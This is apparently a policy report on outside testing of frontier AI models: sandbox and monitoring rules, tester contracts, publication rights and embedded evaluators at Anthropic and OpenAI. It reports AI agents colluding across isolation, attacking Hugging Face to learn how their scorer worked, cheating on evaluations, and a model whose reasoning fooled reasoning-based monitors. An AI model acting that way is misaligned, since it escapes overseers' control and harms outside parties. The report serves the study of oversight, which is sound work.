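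During the test, a monitor that has been given these limits must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds the limits, the monitor must alert a person and end the run. Watching the reasoning alone isn't enough. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning-based monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic says its live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

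OpenAI's statement of 4 August on third-party cyber evaluations listed the right subjects but not the specific requirements testers would have to meet. The company planned to review how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and considers requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and make it clearer who must report an incident and to whom. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over network traffic, and now wants a reason for every decision to allow internet access.

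### The cost to outside scrutiny

Stricter containment rules could mean that fewer outsiders can test models. A hardened sandbox and a live monitor cost money, and trying to break the sandbox takes time that testers often don't have. If a lab wants results in 48 hours and adds a day of safety checks without moving the deadline, testers will have less time to test the model. Tests without internet access may also be less realistic. Irregular argues that access is sometimes critical because real attackers use it, so a test without it could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

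The rules also give the developer more power over outside testers. Anthropic wants a say in whether tests of an unreleased model can use the internet, and a company could use that power to avoid an embarrassing result. Even before the summer's incidents, the first recommendation in RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* was that security concerns shouldn't get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

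Still, the incidents themselves stopped outside testing for a while, and another one could stop it for longer. Anthropic's rules don't apply to people who use its released models with the safeguards on, so most university groups and individual jailbreakers can carry on as before. Checking that a task is solvable and saying what is off limits take little effort and improve the results. The rules are probably justified, as long as labs allow more time for testing and give written reasons when they refuse internet access. Testers should be free to publish those refusals, so readers know which tests never took place.

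### Who is responsible for what

There is no common standard yet for how developers and testers should divide these duties. The checklist below is based on Anthropic's rules, AISI's lessons and the taskforce's measures, and on judgment where those sources leave gaps. It assumes that the tester runs the test environment.

| Duty | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | States in writing whether the model may use the internet, and checks the set-up before granting access | Blocks every connection except the one to the model, tests this before each evaluation, and checks fictional names against real domains |
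| Live monitoring | Tells the tester how the model has misbehaved before, and shares monitoring tools | Runs a monitor that knows the test's limits and sees actions and network traffic as well as reasoning |
| Stop authority | Can cut off the model at any time | Lets any staff member end a run without asking the lab, and ends runs automatically when the model goes out of bounds |
| Incident notice | Warns testers about similar incidents elsewhere, and contacts victims if the tester hasn't done so by an agreed deadline | Tells the victims, the lab and every other client that used the same environment |
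| Liability | Pays for harm that results from its own instructions or from known behaviour it didn't disclose | Pays for harm that results from faults in the environment, and carries insurance |

Liability is the least settled of these. Hurel and colleagues suggest waivers to protect good-faith research, but a waiver binds only the people who sign it. If a model copies the database of a company that hasn't signed one, that company may try to recover its losses from the lab, the tester or both. The contract between the lab and the tester can set out in advance how they would split those losses, but not what they owe the company. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules would at least give courts a standard for judging a tester's precautions.

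## Agreeing on pay, confidentiality and the right to publish

The contract that divides liability usually also covers the tester's pay, what the tester must keep confidential and what it can publish. Testers have little time to negotiate these terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A team that spends a week negotiating the publication clause may lose half its testing time.

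Such contracts are mostly private, but in November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside testers of unreleased models. The excerpts seem to come from at least two agreements, because two call the tester a "Supplier" and the third mentions a "Researcher". OpenAI describes them as illustrative, so other testers may have better or worse terms.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

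One of the supplier excerpts lets the supplier use its work for research, teaching and academic papers, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial. It can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement. The supplier must submit its work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything.

The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing. The full contract may do both, but a tester offered only this wording should ask for them. The tester either keeps the right to use its work or receives a licence from OpenAI to use it, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns what the tester produces. This could be a serious problem for a company that wants to sell the same test to several labs.

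The definition of confidential information is the most important part of the agreement. An ordinary confidentiality agreement mainly protects what a company tells its contractor, but this one also covers what the contractor finds out. Unreleased models are confidential, and so are their outputs and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish. The definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, so results from an unreleased earlier version stay confidential even after a later one is released.

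The other supplier excerpt is even broader. It makes all the supplier's work confidential, on any model, along with the terms of the agreement. Read literally, it would require a supplier to get permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report. It exempts information that is already public, or that the supplier already had or properly got from someone else.

The researcher excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can publish noncommercial work without OpenAI's approval if the results come from a publicly available version. They can also disclose what a law or court requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

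### A serious flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in a March checkpoint of a model that OpenAI plans to release in April. What the tester can publish depends on their agreement with OpenAI and on what the company does next.

| Situation | Supplier's publication clause | Researcher's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't released the model yet | Nothing without written permission | Nothing without written approval |
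| OpenAI releases the March version, flaw included | The finding is no longer confidential under this clause, but the report still needs approval | The tester can publish without approval |
| OpenAI fixes the flaw and releases a later version | The finding stays confidential, with no end date | The tester needs approval or must wait two years, and longer if the finding is a trade secret |
| The tester finds the same flaw in the released product | The finding isn't confidential under this clause, but may need approval if the new work falls under the contract | The tester can publish without approval |

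If OpenAI fixes the flaw, the partnership has served its purpose, but the public may never learn that the model needed fixing. OpenAI reports some of these cases, such as the voice imitation in GPT-4o, but these terms let it choose which ones. The same restriction applies to helpful-only models, because labs don't release them. Under the supplier's clause, a tester who shows that a model could give dangerous help without its safeguards would always need permission to disclose this.

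A two-year wait to publish can also make a finding outdated. A researcher who found a flaw in an unreleased o1 checkpoint in September 2024 would have been free to publish it in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then it would have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust o1.

Until then, the tester can't warn other labs either, although jailbreaks that work on one company's models often work on another's. The excerpts also contain no exception for voluntarily warning a government institute. A jailbreaker with no contract wouldn't be bound by any of these clauses, but wouldn't have had access to the checkpoint.

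### Does OpenAI review only for confidentiality and accuracy?

OpenAI says it wants assessors to be able to publish, and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review.

The best evidence for OpenAI's account comes from METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published version left out: details of the checklist that OpenAI had filled in to support METR's conclusions, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. OpenAI has also let METR publish unflattering results, including its findings on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

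However, a confidentiality review is broad when the contract makes every result from an unreleased model confidential. OpenAI could block a report on a dangerous checkpoint and still truthfully say it had reviewed the report only for confidentiality. Lawyers or engineers could have checked METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol for secrets and errors, so it is hard to see why OpenAI's communications team needed a veto too.

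Published reports can't show how often external tests find serious flaws, because outsiders can't count the reports that were never published. Suppose 20 of 100 tests find a serious flaw and a lab blocks half of those reports. Even if every published report is honest, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) describe a serious flaw, when the true share is 20%.

OpenAI probably does review most reports in the way it describes. If so, it would lose little by writing that limit into the contract.

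### Who pays the tester

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with money, free use of its models or both, and says no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the offer. Even when payment doesn't depend on the result, testers can have other reasons to please a lab.

A fee tends to affect the scope of a test, because the lab decides which questions to pay for. A firm hired to test cyber safeguards may notice signs that the model deceives its users but have no budget to investigate them. Fees also matter when the contract comes up for renewal. If one lab provides 60% of a firm's income, the firm may still receive its full fee this year after a harsh report but lose that income next year. The firm's staff may think of this risk even if nobody at the lab makes a threat.

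Giving a tester free use of models costs a lab less than the tester would pay for the same use. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report from KSL, notes that METR uses the tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that relies on such a subsidy has more to lose than a single test if it falls out with the lab. This pressure might mostly affect METR's choice of words, such as whether to call a result "notable" or "alarming".

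METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't need fees, but it still needs access to companies' models. A general rule against payment would leave testing to the few groups with rich backers. Donors also have their own interests. They may care more about some risks than others, which affects what their grantees test, and some have invested in AI companies.

A proposal published by Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and calls for frontier companies to pay into a common fund for assessments instead. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. A common fund would make testers less dependent on the company they were testing. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so testers would still depend on the industry unless someone else decided who got the money.

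A tester's other business with an AI company can create a bigger conflict of interest than its testing fee. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the conflict in either company's press release. If that deal is worth more to Accenture than the evaluation, refusing a fee for the evaluation would do little to reduce the conflict.

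### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set common terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, planned to release a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, at its launch event. The planned speakers were from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and other organisations.

AEF-1 counts an evaluator as independent only if the company whose system it tests has no organisational or financial control over it. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor holds in it and any evaluation staff who also work for the company or its direct competitors. Under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days of access. The standard also includes a checklist on test conditions and conflicts of interest, which evaluators can publish with their results.

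SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for its work on GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time, but it gave readers a reason to be cautious about the results.

OpenAI's excerpts set out what the tester owes OpenAI, but not how much time the tester gets or who controls it. They also conflict with AEF-1, because a supplier who must keep the agreement's terms secret can't fill in a public checklist about them without permission. SecureBio did publish the agreed testing period, so OpenAI either gave permission or used a different contract.

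The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. All three had speakers on the launch programme, so their adoption is weak evidence that the standard has spread beyond the group that started it. All three are also evaluators, and AEF-1 can do little about short deadlines until labs accept it too.

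*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the rules on conflicts of interest have many loopholes. The question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time, so it misses someone who left the lab last month or hopes to join it next month. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. As evidence, he links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required.

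AEF-1 also doesn't clearly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

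Bak-Coleman's criticism of the employment question is convincing, because it would be easy to ask testers to list their past and prospective employers. This wouldn't weaken the tests as a ban on former lab employees would, since many people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked at a lab. He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure that the prospect of future access puts on testers. That is harder to fix, because disclosure doesn't oblige a lab to invite a critic back.

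### METR's right to say what the redactions changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a way to keep evidence confidential while showing readers how much the conclusions depend on it. For the first review, of a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025). METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

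METR then reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. METR (2025) wrote that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them. Readers can't check a redacted passage themselves, but they have some evidence that the redaction is justified when a reviewer who has read the passage agrees that it should be secret.

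When Anthropic revised some of its reports after METR had commented on them, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. If only the updated review were public, a company could correct a weak report and readers might think it had never had flaws.

A broader pilot gave companies more freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, in which METR had to submit certain reports for review and approval. But companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could also leave unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers couldn't tell whether a company had left halfway through or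 never joined. METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

The approach faced its hardest test in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a German translation of METR's summary, posted by uncutnews.ch, the terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. They allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

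METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also said it had seen no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. Readers couldn't examine the reasoning behind that conclusion, because Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

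Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk that METR was studying. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to which passage.

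Still, Anthropic doesn't seem to have controlled the conclusions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said, in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Investors may not have minded much that Anthropic was moving faster, but the finding that its public report had understated this was plainly unwelcome.

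METR's right to describe the effect of redactions lets it warn readers when those redactions matter. In 2025, METR said that readers had lost little. In November 2026, it said that they were relying on its judgment more than it thought ideal. A tester under OpenAI's supplier terms would need OpenAI's approval to publish either statement.

### Clauses worth insisting on

The clauses below would deal with most of these problems. The ten-day and one-year limits are suggestions, and both sides should agree on them before the lab sends the model.

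| Who should insist | Clause | Sign of trouble it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The lab can remove only listed kinds of information, such as trade secrets and personal data, and gives a written reason each time | The lab calls an embarrassing result confidential |
| Tester | The lab answers within ten working days, and silence counts as approval | The report is still "under review" when the model goes on sale |
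| Tester | The tester can say whether the lab removed anything and whether it affected the conclusions | Readers take a gutted report for a complete one |
| Tester | The tester can publish the terms on access, time, pay and review | A four-day test looks like a thorough one |
| Tester | Secrecy about flaws in checkpoints and helpful-only models ends after one year, except for details that would still help an attacker | Nobody outside ever learns what the lab had to fix |
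| Tester | Either side can announce that the test took place and that it ended early | A lab leaves quietly after seeing the draft |
| Tester | The tester can warn a named government institute about a severe danger | The only people who know of the danger are those with a reason to play it down |
| Tester | The fee is fixed and due on delivery, whether or not the lab approves the report | The wording gets softer as the invoice gets older |
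| Lab | The tester withholds working attack details until there is a fix or an agreed date has passed | The report serves as instructions for attackers |
| Lab | The lab can correct factual errors and publish a reply, but can't change the conclusions | A report blames the released model for a fault in an old checkpoint |
| Lab | The tester discloses stakes, other business, and past and prospective jobs, at the lab and at its competitors | A rival's investor turns out to have written the harshest page |
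| Lab | The tester can't use early access for trading or for its own products | The tester launches a competing product a week after the model |

A small team with ten days' notice won't get all of these terms. If it can get only one, it should probably choose the right to say whether redactions affected its conclusions. The lab can grant that without revealing anything confidential, and if it refuses, the team has a reason to consider turning down the work.

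## Placing outside assessors inside the company

Even testers with generous publication rights can only ask for records they know about. An assessor working inside the company can find others and ask the engineers who made them what they mean. Companies had tried this on a small scale before the summer of 2026. Earlier that year, a red-teamer spent about three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, many more people wanted to know what went on inside the labs.

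### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved in the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, and OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the second visit they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put the data together. On the third they received a fuller set of transcripts, because they had told OpenAI that the earlier set was incomplete.

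Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible hacking tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked.

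The extra visits improved the report. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a name in the messages, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have misunderstood who was giving the orders.

Six days was still a short time for three people on site to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, which came to more than 70 per person per day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. The report's figures on what kinds of messages the agents in the transcripts sent therefore deserve more caution than its finding that those agents worked together.

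OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope, excluding earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

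METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this pressure affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding.

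### A pilot and several promises

OpenAI began another experiment on 21 July, the day it disclosed the attack, so the parties had probably agreed on it before the disclosure. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff until 11 August. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed there.

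The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it during the test.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions, something they had been able to do in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret, because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. That reason doesn't explain why the testers couldn't mention the redactions.

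On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI that day, and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluations.

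ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge, because a company can have outsiders assess its safety controls without treating them like employees.

The companies and the evaluators spent part of the autumn negotiating. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

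### Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier at the time of the announcement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

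The table also uses ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* for Accenture, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* for Apollo, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

| Team | Duration | Scope | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
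|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | In place by 15 October | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | Anthropic must approve publication |
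| Accenture at Anthropic | – | Red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Direct conversations with employees, as planned in September | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people) | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Employees selected by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable |
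| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably another test of its monitoring | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes findings as the work progresses |

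Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR has to keep the embedded team's work separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions make sense, since METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors.

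Accenture's position has become less clear. In September Anthropic said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", with the details still to be worked out. By mid-October only METR had access at that level, and Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage.

At OpenAI, METR can choose what to investigate within one training run, query the run's checkpoints and study its records. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR may learn a lot about that run without being able to say whether any problems it finds also occur in others.

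Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well help make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has less reason to treat its findings as an independent check.

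### OpenAI's six protocols

OpenAI has protocols on scoping, the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo and Transluce have announced terms that give some idea of how the protocols work in practice.

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer. The claims are that OpenAI's training didn't encourage subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

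Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI doesn't have to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce's staff work on site at OpenAI, which gives them devices, a workspace and computing power. They can read raw reasoning traces, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests, which matters because they are assessing OpenAI's tests.

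If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so Transluce has nobody outside the organisation to appeal to.

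**Staff discussions and attestation.** Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor during part of a training run. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has advantages, since the engineer may be mistaken and a company will find it harder to disown a formal statement than something an employee said in a meeting. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI may guess who talked, especially as it chose whom Apollo could talk to. Other employees can approach the assessors, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry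 it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to complain about a manager will probably stay silent. It would help if assessors could take such cases to the board's committee without naming the employee.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI could use this power to keep out a known critic, so it is good that Transluce has published the permitted grounds for screening.

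A cooling-off period stops assessors from taking certain jobs for a fixed time after an assessment. Covering jobs at rival labs protects the company's secrets. To protect the public, the period would also have to cover jobs at the assessed company, which AEF-1's checklist doesn't ask about.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Transluce faces a tighter restriction, because it will test at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. The agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran on several models, including an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

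### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September, six days after the two chief executives made their pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter lists five minimum conditions, and neither company meets all of them.

Under the signatories' condition on independence, frontier companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. METR and Transluce do well on this condition, since neither is taking payment for the work. Accenture doesn't, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with no financial or operational dependence on the company. A firm of Accenture's size might meet that standard, but the signatories' rule against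 other significant business is stricter.

The signatories also want the assessors to come from several organisations with different expertise, and to be free to say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four teams. Two of them, Apollo and METR, will both look for signs of misbehaviour in training, so their conclusions may differ. At Anthropic, only METR has deep access, although the company is in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

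The signatories would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this, but SecureBio needs permission to publish anything. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost everything Transluce sees. However, Transluce can contact a board committee directly, which the signatories also ask for.

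Protection from retaliation is harder to judge from outside. The signatories want safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and they want funding to continue after an unflattering report. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that evaluators think about how companies will react even when no one has threatened them.

The last condition is that assessors have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, though its restrictions on model architecture and legal documents go beyond those exceptions. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

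Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before his organisation announced these terms. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Transluce may have been right to accept, because it will learn things it couldn't learn from outside. But if evaluators keep accepting less than their own minimum, the labs will have little reason to offer more.

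### The critics and the dismissed employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because people often write down doubts in chat that they leave out of official documents, and an assessor who could search those messages wouldn't need to know in advance whom to ask.

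OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All this may be true, but OpenAI could know what Altman had promised without an industry standard, and the evaluators had published their conditions two months earlier.

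Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses, but Transluce's description of its access supports the objection. Different terms can be reasonable, since a team studying a model's internals needs different access from one that interviews staff, but they make it harder for readers to tell whether a team found no problems or lacked the access to look for them.

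OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. When the company announced the November programme, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to quietly retract it.

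The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, and the employees' later criticism doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for helping evaluators or supporting the programme. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make their colleagues less frank with Apollo, because they will remember what happened to the last person in regular contact with outside investigators.

Anthropic's critics have focused on Accenture and on the size of METR's team. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help Accenture evaluate models, and that the partnership isn't exclusive. Those are good reasons to consult Accenture, but they don't address the concern about its commercial tie to Anthropic.

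Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. It may matter more that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

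### The first reports

By late November 2026 OpenAI's new assessors had published no findings. Transluce wasn't due to start until December, and Apollo hadn't said when its four months would begin. The Hugging Face report and the summary of the summer pilot were still the main public results of embedded work at OpenAI.

SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the August one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

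METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating came out only weeks after the company announced the embedded team. METR may have done the work under an older agreement, and that makes it an uncertain test of the new arrangement. Anthropic could reportedly redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas in October it had promised to redact only narrow categories. If METR did the work under the new arrangement, the October promise was weaker than it sounded.

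## Reporting flaws found without an invitation

Most people who could find a flaw in a released model have no agreement with the company except its terms of service. Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account finds a universal jailbreak for a popular chatbot. No secrecy clause stops her from publishing it, but she has no contact at the company and no promise that it won't ban or sue her.

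### Bans and lawsuits

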